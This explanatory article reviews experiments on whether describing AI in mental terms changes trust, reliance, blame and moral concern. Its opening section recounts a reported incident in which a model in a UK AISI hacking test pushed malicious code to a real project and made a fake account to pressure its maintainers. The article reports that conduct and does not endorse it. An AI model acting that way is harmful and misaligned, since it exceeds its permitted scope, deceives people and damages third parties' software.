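# Does mentalistic language about AI change trust, reliance, blame and moral concern?

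## What is mentalistic language about AI, and what is it feared to do?

Mentalistic language about AI is wording that attributes mental states or acts, such as thinking, knowing, wanting or feeling, to an AI system. An example is "The model lied to the programmers about who it was." "The model's emails to the programmers presented their sender as a human user" reports much the same event without a mental verb. Critics of mentalistic language say it makes people trust machines too much, blame them instead of their makers, and care about them without reason. Researchers can test these causal claims by giving different wordings to different groups of people and comparing what they then believe and do.

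The two sentences about the emails describe a real event. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people in nine of 43 runs. In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project. After an outside developer warned the project's maintainers, it opened a second account and used it to vouch for the code. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes that phrase in describing the run.

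AISI (2026) kept closer to behaviour and described the model as "creating fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer", but even "to pressure" attributes an aim to the model. Purpose is hard to remove from such a report, and removing it loses information. The word "dishonesty" also correctly conveys that the false statements served the task and were not random errors.

### Kinds of wording

Anthropic's phrase is a description, meaning wording that people use about a system. Self-reference is wording that a system uses about itself in its output. For example, in the same incident, Mythos 5 wrote to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). That case is unusual because the model was posing as a human. Most self-reference reaches users who know they are dealing with software, as when a chatbot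 begins an answer with "I think".

An outright claim that a system has feelings or is conscious goes further than either, since "The model thinks the answer is 12" leaves open whether the model feels anything. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that LaMDA, the company's language model, was conscious. In the transcripts he released, LaMDA said it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times", as Shevlin (2026) recounts in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. Such a claim can come from a person, the system, or both. A result about one of these uses of language may not apply to another. For example, readers might be unaffected by the verb "thinks" in a headline but quite moved by a chatbot's report that it is sad.

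Mentalistic language is one kind of anthropomorphic language, which ascribes any human trait to a system, including names, social roles and bodily metaphors. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) sorted anthropomorphic language into four groups for an experiment, in which such wording did not raise trust overall.

| Class | What the wording does | Examples |
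|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | Presents the system as something that perceives, thinks or experiences | know, believe, decide |
| Agency | Presents the system as acting with some intention or independence | collect, monitor, choose |
| Biological metaphor | Names computational parts after parts of the body | neural net, neuron, synapse |
| Communicator | Presents the system as a party to a conversation | ask, tell |

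The classes overlap, as Inie and colleagues concede. "Decide" belongs under both cognizer and agency, and "see" is a bodily metaphor that also implies cognition. Some terms in the table aren't mentalistic. "Neural net" borrows from the body but, unlike "believe", ascribes no mental state.

The agency class is close to what linguists would call agentive framing, where the grammar makes the AI the doer, as the active verb does in "the AI recommended a drug". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even a plain sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

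Experimenters test such wording by writing two versions of the same text. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) created these versions by editing published articles. In one version, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The versions match well but not perfectly, since a reader could think that not understanding how a model makes decisions is different from not understanding its mechanisms.

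### What the critics fear

Freire and colleagues count 21 concerns in the literature about treating AI as human-like. The one that comes up most readily is misplaced trust. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) suggests that human-like framing might lead people to credit a chatbot with expertise and authority, and then to rely too heavily on its advice. Inie and colleagues cite several earlier papers that raise the same concern, and add that the damage would be greatest where stakes are high, such as in medical diagnosis or financial decisions. Hou and colleagues cite other researchers who worry most about young children, the elderly and people with illnesses or disabilities.

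A related fear is that people will overestimate what a system can do. Someone who sees a program find patterns in data and hears it called intelligent may assume that it is equally good at ethical judgement. The linguist Emily Bender similarly objects to "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, because it suggests that the model perceives things. Experts may also overestimate these systems. Freire and colleagues report that Kambhampati and colleagues, who are AI researchers, think calling a model's intermediate text its "thoughts" or "reasoning" has led their own field to do so and to pursue doubtful lines of research.

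Another fear is that mentalistic language obscures who is to blame. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that a phrase like "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the training data, set the thresholds and put the system to use. It makes responsibility look less clear than saying that a company configured, tested and deployed a product with known limits. Part of this argument doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the software's mind. A purchasing contract that requires software to "see an apple" is worse than one that states the image conditions and the tolerable error rate. Experiments on readers can't test that part, but they can test whether people blame the developer less after reading sentences that present AI as the agent.

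Moral concern here means the view that how people treat an AI matters for the AI's own sake. The fear is that mentalistic language will lead users to empathise with a system that has no feelings, and perhaps to neglect other people for its sake. Shevlin takes this risk seriously but also argues that language models may warrant limited, graded attributions of belief and desire. Using the word "unwarranted" therefore assumes an answer to an open question. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Freire and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that they will exist by 2100. An experiment can show that certain wording increases moral concern, but not whether that concern is mistaken, because that depends on facts about the system.

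### The chain from wording to effect

Most of these fears share a causal story:

wording → mind attribution → trust, reliance, blame or moral concern

Mind attribution is how far a person believes a system has mental capacities. The concern is that mental words raise this belief, and that the belief then changes how people treat the system. Hou and colleagues observe that arguments against anthropomorphic language often rest on the "largely unexamined assumption" that people perceive an AI differently when a text describes it in human terms.

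Each link can fail separately. The wording may not change readers' beliefs, because they take "the model wants more data" as shorthand, as they would "the car doesn't want to start". Shevlin calls such attributions ironic, and calls an attribution unironic if the speaker would sincerely endorse it when asked. Lemoine's attributions to LaMDA were unironic, as shown by his seeking a lawyer for it.

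Beliefs about AI may also change without the feared result. Psychologists usually split mind attribution into thinking (planning, self-control, communication) and feeling (pain, pleasure, consciousness), and the two may have different effects. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, summarised by Freire and colleagues, people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while people who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. The researchers did not manipulate these beliefs, so the study does not show that they caused the difference in advice-taking. But the results make it doubtful that "seeing a mind" in a machine is a single belief with a single effect. Wording that suggests an AI can feel might increase moral concern without affecting reliance, or might even reduce reliance.

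Wording might also affect judgments without changing how much mind readers attribute to the AI. A sentence with the AI as its subject could lead even readers who think the system has no mind to blame it, merely because the sentence names no one else. Researchers who record only wording and blame cannot distinguish this effect from one that depends on mind attribution.

### Why wording might matter, and why it might not

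The best-known account of when people see human traits in other things is a psychological theory. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed three determinants. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is the ideas about humans that come to mind when a person tries to make sense of something else. People know humans best, so they start from those ideas until they have a better model of the thing. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to explain and understand the thing's behaviour. The third, sociality motivation, is the desire for company. Mental words would act mainly through the first, by bringing ideas about humans to mind. The two motives depend more on the reader and the situation, so on this theory the same sentence should affect a lonely or puzzled person more than someone who has company and understands the system.

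The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a different reason to expect mental language to catch on, which is that it helps people predict what a thing will do. He distinguishes three ways to make such predictions. From the physical stance, one reasons from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will function as its designers built it to. From the intentional stance, one treats it as if it had beliefs and goals and asks what would be rational for it to do. The intentional stance is often the practical choice for a chess program. One predicts that the program will move its queen because it "wants" to protect her. Freire and colleagues stress that this commits nobody to a view about what the program really is. Dennett's account therefore explains why the words are useful, but it also allows that readers may use them only for prediction and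 draw no further conclusion.

Much the same goes for the finding that researchers call "computers are social actors". As Brookings summarises it, people respond to digital systems with the social habits they use on one another, even when they know they are dealing with software. This shows that it takes little to trigger a social response. But if people respond socially without prompting from a text, a text can add less to that response.

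Wording may also have little effect because many people already have views about AI and experience of it, which a few mental verbs in a news article may not outweigh. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said that they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. The chatbot's behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question, seemed to drive those judgements more than simple statements of empathy did. Readers also attend to content. If two descriptions agree on what a system does and what could go wrong, readers may form the same opinion whether the system "decides" or "computes".

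### How the experiments measure an effect

Studies do not always distinguish between trust, reliance and overreliance. Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on a system, and reliance is what the person does with its output. If a student asks a chatbot what year a bridge opened, she shows trust by marking 6 out of 7 next to "I would depend on this system" on a questionnaire, reliance by copying the chatbot's answer into her essay, and overreliance by copying it when it is wrong. She might also rely on the answer with little trust in the chatbot, because the essay is due in ten minutes.

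Studies that describe imaginary products can measure trust but not reliance, because participants have no output to adopt. Inie and colleagues, for example, asked people which of two fictional systems they would be more likely to trust as users, and which they thought would give better output. To detect overreliance, experimenters have to plant wrong answers. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments in which Shaw and Nave did this with 1,372 people. Participants could consult an AI assistant on reasoning problems, and those with access to faulty advice scored worse than people who had no assistant. Shaw and Nave did not vary the wording, so their experiments show that overreliance happens but not whether mentalistic language increases it.

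To test whether wording has an effect, researchers randomly assign each participant to read one of two versions. The two groups then differ in age, temperament and experience with AI only by chance, and in a large sample these differences mostly even out. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely cause. A survey without random assignment lacks this safeguard, since people who see minds in chatbots may differ from others in many ways.

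Cohen's d expresses the size of a difference between two groups in a unit that allows comparison across studies:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's mean. If trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5, and readers of the mentalistic text average 0.3 points higher, then d is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though these labels are rough. At d = 0.2, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. At d = 0.8, this happens about 71% of the time.

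A study may find no clear difference because none exists or because its sample was too small to reveal one. The Bayes factor helps distinguish these cases. It is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For example, getting 50 heads in 100 tosses is about 7.7 times as probable with a fair coin as with one that lands heads 60% of the time, so the Bayes factor is about 7.7 in favour of fairness. Researchers commonly read a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. A factor near 1 means that the data give little reason to prefer either hypothesis.

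The Bayes factor depends on the rival hypothesis, though. If the fair coin is compared with one that lands heads 51% of the time, the same 100 tosses give a factor of about 1.02, which is almost no evidence either way. Similarly, a Bayes factor can be strong evidence against a large effect of wording but little evidence for or against a very small one.

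## Do people trust an AI more when it is described in mental terms?

Experiments so far have mostly not found that people trust an AI more when it is described in mental terms. The two largest compared anthropomorphic descriptions of AI with plainer ones, and neither found that the anthropomorphic wording raised trust or improved opinions of AI overall. Both varied mental verbs, such as "understands", together with wording that presents AI as an agent, so they cannot isolate the effect of the mental verbs. There were some exceptions for particular products, age groups and labels, but few can be attributed to the mental words.

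### Opinions of AI after reading edited articles

Hou and colleagues tested the kind of text people come across online. Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States with no training in computer science. Each read 7 to 8 pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon. The pages came from explainers, news features and company announcements that the researchers judged neutral towards AI.

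They edited these articles in two ways. They replaced verbs that readers associate with people with more mechanical ones, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also changed the grammar so that people use the AI to do what it does by itself in the anthropomorphic version. In the anthropomorphic text, recommenders are "smart engines" that "power your everyday experiences on the Internet". In the plain text, they are "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to influence what people buy. Both versions are realistic ways of writing about AI, but they differ in more than their mental words. The plain condition also included some mental language, since "an in-depth reasoning process" was an answer option in the comprehension quiz for the language-model articles.

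Participants answered questions on five subjects before and after reading:

- who is responsible when the use of AI leads to harm
- whether humans may lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers
- how much safety testing can achieve
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The researchers derived 13 outcomes from the answers and calculated for each one:

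effect of wording = (average change after the anthropomorphic text) − (average change after the plain text)

Comparing changes in ratings matters here because the groups started at different levels. Before reading, people assigned to the anthropomorphic text on language models rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale than people assigned to the plain text. Exclusions may have contributed to this gap. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine quiz questions right, which removed 38 of 200 people from the plain group and 25 of 200 from the anthropomorphic group, and left 815 of 900 overall. After reading, ratings rose by 0.13 points in both groups.

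| Average change after reading, on five-point scales | Language models, anthropomorphic | Language models, plain | Recommenders, anthropomorphic | Recommenders, plain | Text on AI dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

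When the two technologies were pooled, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. This is moderate evidence, and it is stronger against effects of about half a point on a five-point scale than against much smaller ones. The outcomes also overlap, since one of them combines six of the others. The evidence for language models alone is weaker. It favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and leaned slightly towards an effect on the question about teachers (a Bayes factor of 1.6).

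A result like this could also arise if nothing people read in one sitting changes their opinions. To check, Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people articles about the dangers of AI, including a news feature on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about them. This group's view of AI's effect on society became much less favourable (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell (a Bayes factor of 37). A single reading session can therefore change opinions on these two subjects. The other 11 outcomes showed no clear change, so this check doesn't confirm that the questions about them were sensitive enough to detect one.

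One of the 11 was fear of losing control of AI, which is surprising given the articles' subject. It was probably among them because the researchers asked different questions before and after the articles to avoid repetition. The later statements, such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI, seem harder to agree with, and agreement fell in every group. It fell least among people who read the text on dangers, so the text may well have had an effect that the before-and-after comparison hid.

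The same row of the table shows that the articles' subject mattered far more than whether they used human-like words. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points after the articles on language models and 0.72 after those on recommenders, a difference of 0.37. The drops after the anthropomorphic and plain versions, averaged over both technologies, differed by 0.03.

The researchers also tested whether readers start using anthropomorphic language themselves. Participants described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases in their descriptions. For the articles on language models, the Bayes factor was about 18 in favour of no difference between the two versions, the strongest evidence of no effect in the study. For recommenders the result was inconclusive. People who read about AI dangers seemed to use more anthropomorphic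 phrases afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the reported Bayes factor of 2.7 is too low to count as even moderate evidence.

None of this measures trust in a particular product. A person may think AI is bad for society and still trust a chatbot to check her tax return.

### Choosing between products

Inie and colleagues came closer to measuring trust of that kind. They wrote pitches of under 80 words for 16 fictional products and paired the products by type, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. Each product had an anthropomorphic pitch and a plain one. For example, the restaurant app re-Commender "understands your dining preferences" in one and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the other. Whenever the 954 participants saw a pair, one product, chosen at random, had its anthropomorphic pitch and the other had its plain one. Some participants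 chose between the two products based on personal trust, some based on expected output, and some based on each in turn.

Random assignment largely offsets differences in the products' appeal, because each product appears in its anthropomorphic version about half the time. If wording makes no difference, anthropomorphic versions should therefore win about half of all choices. They won 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust (51.0%) and 2,529 of 4,968 choices about output (50.9%). Chance could easily produce differences from half as small as these.

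For one pair of products, participants' choices depended much more on the product than on the wording. Shoppr plans meals and orders groceries, and WardrobEase reorders socks and jeans. Across the study's two rounds, participants chose Shoppr as the one they would trust in 81% of cases when it had the anthropomorphic pitch and in 79% when it had the plain one. Many of the reasons participants gave in their comments concerned what could go wrong. One participant who had chosen a self-driving truck over a self-driving bus wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people."

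However, a forced choice shows which of two products a person prefers, but not how much they trust either. Many participants commented that they trusted neither and had picked the less bad option. Large differences between products could also hide a small effect of wording.

### An effect that stayed with the products

In the first round of the study, with 333 people, mental words seemed to raise trust. Inie and colleagues gave each type of product one class of anthropomorphic wording. Recommenders and personal assistants got the cognizer class, which uses verbs such as "understands", "knows" and "remembers". For these products, participants chose the anthropomorphic version 56.5% of the time when asked about personal trust (p < 0.001). No other class was chosen significantly more than half the time.

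But each class of wording had been paired with particular types of product, so either the wording or the product could have caused the result. In a second round with 621 new participants, the researchers moved each class to different products. They now described recommenders and assistants with agency words, such as "collects", "monitors" and "picks", and tutoring and shopping apps with cognizer words.

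| Products | Wording class, first round | Anthropomorphic version chosen | Wording class, second round | Anthropomorphic version chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders and personal assistants | Cognizer | 56.5% | Agency | 55.0% |
| Self-driving vehicles and drones | Agency | 47.3% | Biological metaphor | 49.2% |
| Legal and health tools | Biological metaphor | 47.6% | Communicator | 51.1% |
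| Tutoring and shopping apps | Communicator | 51.6% | Cognizer | 49.8% |

The preference was limited to the recommenders and assistants. Mental verbs had no effect for tutoring and shopping apps, and agency words worked about as well as mental verbs had for the original products. After only one round, the researchers would probably have reported that describing AI as a thinker makes people trust it.

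The pitch still seemed to matter for those products. Over both rounds, participants preferred re-Commender to its rival, a stock-trading app called IntelliTrade, in 70% of cases when re-Commender had the anthropomorphic pitch and IntelliTrade the plain one. When the pitches were swapped, the figure was 58%. This effect appeared again with new participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When asked which product would give better output, participants chose the anthropomorphic versions 55.0% of the time in the first round but 49.9% in the second, so that effect did not recur.

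The wording of the pitches suggests another explanation. In the second round's anthropomorphic pitch, the finance app MonAI Maker will "remind you when you have bills and expenses due". In the plain pitch, the customer can use the data "to set up reminders". A busy person might prefer the first app because it does more for them, not because they think it has a mind. Some of the plain pitches also read awkwardly. In the first round, the email assistant Cameron ran on "machine conditioning" instead of machine learning, and re-Commender would "classify new restaurants you might enjoy". It is hard to remove human-like words without changing the meaning or style, and any such change can be mistaken for an effect of anthropomorphism.

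For drones, people at first preferred the plain wording. In the first round, the anthropomorphic pitches described drones that patrolled on their own and sought out enemy targets, and only 43% of the personal-trust choices went to those versions. People may reasonably be less willing to trust a military machine that seems to act independently. In the second round, which used biological metaphors, the anthropomorphic versions received 49.5% of the choices, so the preference for plain wording almost disappeared. Anyone who claims that anthropomorphic language generally raises trust would have to explain why more independence attracted customers to a budgeting app but put them off a drone.

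### Older participants

Critics worry particularly about older people. Inie and colleagues found that age was the only personal characteristic related to participants' choices. Gender, education, socio-economic status and knowledge of computers were not related. People aged 61 to 65 chose the anthropomorphic version in 81 of 120 personal-trust choices (67.5%).

Those 120 choices came from about 15 people, who made eight each. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble one another, so the test understates the uncertainty. The researchers also looked at 11 age bands, which made it more likely that one would stand out by chance. The preference did appear in both rounds (23 of 32 choices, then 58 of 88), which is evidence for a real effect.

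Participants over 65, the next age group up, chose the anthropomorphic version 61% of the time in the first round and 40% in the second, which gives little reason to think that susceptibility grows with age. A reversal that large suggests that results from so few people can be unstable. Inie and colleagues decline to generalise from these groups, and settling the question would require a study of several hundred older people.

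### The word "AI" itself

Some participants in the same study misunderstood the plain pitches. One trusted the email assistant Cameron with their data "more than any AI", apparently not realising that Cameron was an AI, since the plain pitch called it "automatic pattern matching". Another thought a legal tool would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks. The tool did use them, but the plain pitch called them "weighted networks". In these cases the supposedly more accurate wording raised trust by hiding what the product was.

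These are single comments, but an earlier experiment found something similar. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, first asked 397 people for their impressions of one of ten terms. People found "artificial intelligence" more human-like than most of the other terms, especially "computer program" and "technical system", and more capable than "algorithm" or "machine learning". If people trust a machine more when it seems human-like and capable, "artificial intelligence" should have produced the most trust in the second experiment.

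Langer and colleagues had 622 people read about a decision at work, made either by a human manager or by a system under one of six names. One story was about a factory worker who was told which part of a machine to check, and the other was about a call-centre employee whose performance was judged from recordings of his calls. The researchers reported that people trusted the system more when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence".

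The ranking also depended on the task. Of the six names, readers trusted "sophisticated statistical model" most for judging employees and least for assigning repairs. They may have pictured different machines when they read "statistical model" and "robot", and judged each by its fitness for the task. Names can therefore affect trust, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect comes from how much mind a name suggests. It also measured trust with a single question. The names made no detectable difference on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

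When people in the first experiment compared the system directly with a human on 13 tasks, its name made no detectable difference to their ratings either. Their ratings varied greatly by task. On average, they expected the system to beat humans at forecasting the weather but to do worse at diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to treat every name as meaning "not a human".

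### Cars that are humanlike, trustworthy or reliable

An experiment with a self-driving car is often cited as a reason to expect mental descriptions to raise trust. Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported in *The mind in the machine* (2014) that people trusted a humanlike car more. But the car had a name and a voice as well as a humanlike description, so the result cannot show what the description would have done alone.

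Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, studied AI systems that assist a human driver, which people can more easily regard as tools. Their 478 participants read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then three scenarios about help with planning, parking and steering. The scenarios differed between the two groups only in which term they used. Many philosophers think that "trustworthy", though not a mental verb, implies goodwill or moral understanding, while "reliable" implies only steady performance.

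Calling the system "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no clear difference to how confident people said they would be driving with it. Average confidence was 3.42 out of 5 for "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable". The label also had no detectable effect on blame, a combined score for acceptance of the technology, or whether people intended to use it. Readers of the "trustworthy" version were no more likely to call the AI competent or to trust it to serve their interests.

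Two of the eight questions about acceptance showed a difference. People who read "trustworthy" were somewhat more likely to think the system would be easy to learn. If the label had no effect, a difference that large would still appear about 5% of the time, so finding one among eight questions would not be surprising. They were also more likely to agree that AI in cars cares about our well-being. That difference is harder to dismiss, because one that large would appear by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

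The label may not have caused even this effect. The definition that came with it said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that this sentence may have influenced participants. Whatever the cause, people credited the system with something like concern for them without showing the other effects, such as greater willingness to use it.

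## Does calling an AI a companion change beliefs about its mind, and do those beliefs change its use?

A short video that presents language models as companions leads people to attribute somewhat more mind to them, but it is much less clear that people then use the models differently. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, and found that people who had watched the companion video adopted a model's answers about as often as other participants. Other researchers have found that people who see more intelligence in a chatbot follow its advice more often, but this is a correlation, and the experiments that could show a cause have mostly not found one.

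### Machines, tools and companions

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to one of three videos, all under five minutes long, or to no video. The videos follow Dennett's three stances:

- The machine video takes the physical stance. It explains that a model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picks one of the likeliest.
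- The tool video takes the design stance. It lists uses, such as summarising text, and gives tips on writing requests.
- The companion video takes the intentional stance. Its narrator says that using a model is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and calls models "social and intelligent beings".

All three videos have the same narrator and a similar section on how models learn from huge amounts of text. Afterwards, participants rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers then grouped together capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together.

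| Average rating, 1 to 7 | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Judging from the reported confidence intervals, the overall difference of 0.36 points corresponds to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.4, between small and medium. The difference appeared again nine months later, when 604 new people rated ten of the capacities. But an average of 2.15 for emotional capacities is close to "not at all", so the video did not persuade many people that language models feel. The label "emotional" is also loose, because the group includes having intentions and holding beliefs, which most people would count as thinking.

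Some of the difference may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. The instructions asked those who had watched a video to answer from both their prior experience and what they had just learned. Someone who had just heard that models develop empathy could report this as the lesson of the video without believing it. Chen and colleagues checked part of this by leaving out the five capacities that the companion video mentions, and the difference remained. Participants were therefore not just repeating the script, though they could still have guessed what it implied about the other 35 capacities.

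The videos differ in their images as well as their words. The companion video shows the model as a robot figure, while the other two show it as a box labelled "LLM". The experiment tests each presentation as a whole, so its results can't show how much the mental verbs contributed.

Neither the machine video nor the tool video had a detectable effect on mind attribution. People who watched no video gave an average rating of 2.44. They already attributed little feeling and a fair amount of thinking to language models, and several minutes of video about next-word prediction did not detectably change that. Switching from mental to mechanical wording may therefore not lower mind attribution, even if calling the model a caring friend can raise it.

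### A news story that made no difference

In a conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) tested a similar number of people, 529, and found that using anthropomorphic rather than computational metaphors in a news story had no effect on their ratings of ChatGPT's capacities for thinking and experience. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but not above adults. For experience, they rated it below all of these except robots.

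Chance is unlikely to explain the different results. If Stone divided his participants into two equal groups, he would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the one Chen and colleagues found. The materials probably matter more. A metaphor in a news story helps describe something else, whereas the companion video is about what language models are like and states outright that they understand and care about people. People can take a metaphor as shorthand more easily than a claim that the model "truly cares about you".

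Participants also had to stay on each page until its video had had time to finish, and to write down one or two things they had learned, whereas people skim the news. But the amount of material is probably not the main reason for the difference, because several pages of anthropomorphic wording did not change opinions of AI in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, though they did not ask about mind attribution. Most plausibly, explicit claims about a model's inner life change beliefs, while incidental mental wording mostly doesn't. A direct test would have to put the same claims into a news story or leave them out of a companion video.

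### Trust followed what the description promised

Trust was highest after the tool video. If seeing more mind in a model made people trust it more, trust should have been highest after the companion video. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "I trust the results from LLMs" averaged 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. This gap is about as large, in standard deviations, as the companion video's effect on mind attribution.

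The word "tool" may have had little effect on trust, since practical knowledge could have raised it whatever the narrator called the model. The tool video taught people to make their requests specific and to ask again if the output was poor. Its viewers were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39, against 4.70 with no video), as were viewers of the machine video (5.15).

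Earlier experiments also suggest that a description affects people's opinion of a system by setting their expectations. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 140 people planned a holiday with what they thought was a chatbot. It was actually one of five customer-support workers, who did not know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant. Depending on their group, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. A control group read no metaphor.

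Before the conversation, people who had read a description of the bot as a toddler or teenager expected it to be less usable than those who had read a description of it as an executive or professional (2.41 against 3.10 out of 5). Afterwards, the toddler and teenager groups rated it more usable (4.02 against 3.58). They were also more willing to keep using the service (4.25 against 3.42, d ≈ 0.7). Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. On this account, the ability to compare flights is more impressive in a bot described as a toddler, because people expected less of it.

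All four metaphors compare the bot to a person, so the differences came from the kind of person each metaphor suggested. In a further experiment, people who had not yet used the system were more drawn to metaphors that suggested competence and warmth. A flattering description may therefore attract people to a product and then disappoint them when they use it. Experiments that measure trust after a description but before any use can detect only the initial attraction.

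In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had people talk to the same mental health support chatbot after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. According to MIT News, what people read influenced how they perceived the chatbot and communicated with it. Most of those who read that it was caring believed it, and they rated its performance higher than people who believed it was manipulative.

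That last comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment might suggest, because it groups people by what they came to believe, and trusting people may be more likely to believe that a chatbot cares. The design still suggests that how much mind a description implies may matter less than whether that mind seems competent and well-meaning. Calling a chatbot "manipulative" attributes at least as much mind to it as calling it "caring" does, but few people would expect it to increase trust.

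### Adopting wrong answers

Chen and colleagues measured reliance in their second experiment, in August 2025. The 604 participants watched one of the same videos or none, then answered eight hard questions with two possible answers each. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to get from the mouth to the stomach. With each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from Theta, a fictional language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Independently of that, half contained a contradiction.

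Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.8% after no video, 75.1% after the machine video and 74.4% after the tool video. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The companion video raised mind attribution in this sample too, but it did not detectably change reliance.

The experiment also provides a good example of overreliance. Across all groups, people agreed with Theta on about 80% of the questions it got wrong and 71% of those it got right. But not everyone who agreed with a wrong answer did so because of Theta. Someone who already thought that food takes 30 seconds would have given that answer anyway, and the experiment had no group that worked without Theta for comparison.

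A simple model gives a rough idea of how much Theta contributed. Suppose that people adopted Theta's answer on a fixed share of questions, *f*, and otherwise answered as they would have alone, with a probability *a* of being right:

agreement when Theta is right = f + (1 − f) × a = 0.71

agreement when Theta is wrong = f + (1 − f) × (1 − a) = 0.80

These equations give an *f* of about 0.5 and an *a* of about 0.4. On these assumptions, people working alone would have got about 59% of the questions wrong. Theta's wrong answers increased that to 80%, so they account for about 20 of those 80 percentage points. Its right answers increased the share of questions people got right from 41% to 71%.

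The model may also explain why people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, even if they did not find falsehoods more convincing. The researchers chose questions outside common knowledge, and where many people have a mistaken hunch, a wrong answer will match it more often than a right one. The difference between 71% and 80% could also be chance, since a difference that large would appear about 6% of the time if correctness had no effect. Because these figures combine all four groups, they show that people over-rely on a language model, but not whether the way it is described makes them do so.

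The videos did change how people treated contradictions. One of Theta's answers stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica's government had completely banned diving there, and then that licensed companies run diving tours. Overall, participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers. Chen and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and a pattern this strong would appear by chance only about 1% of the time.

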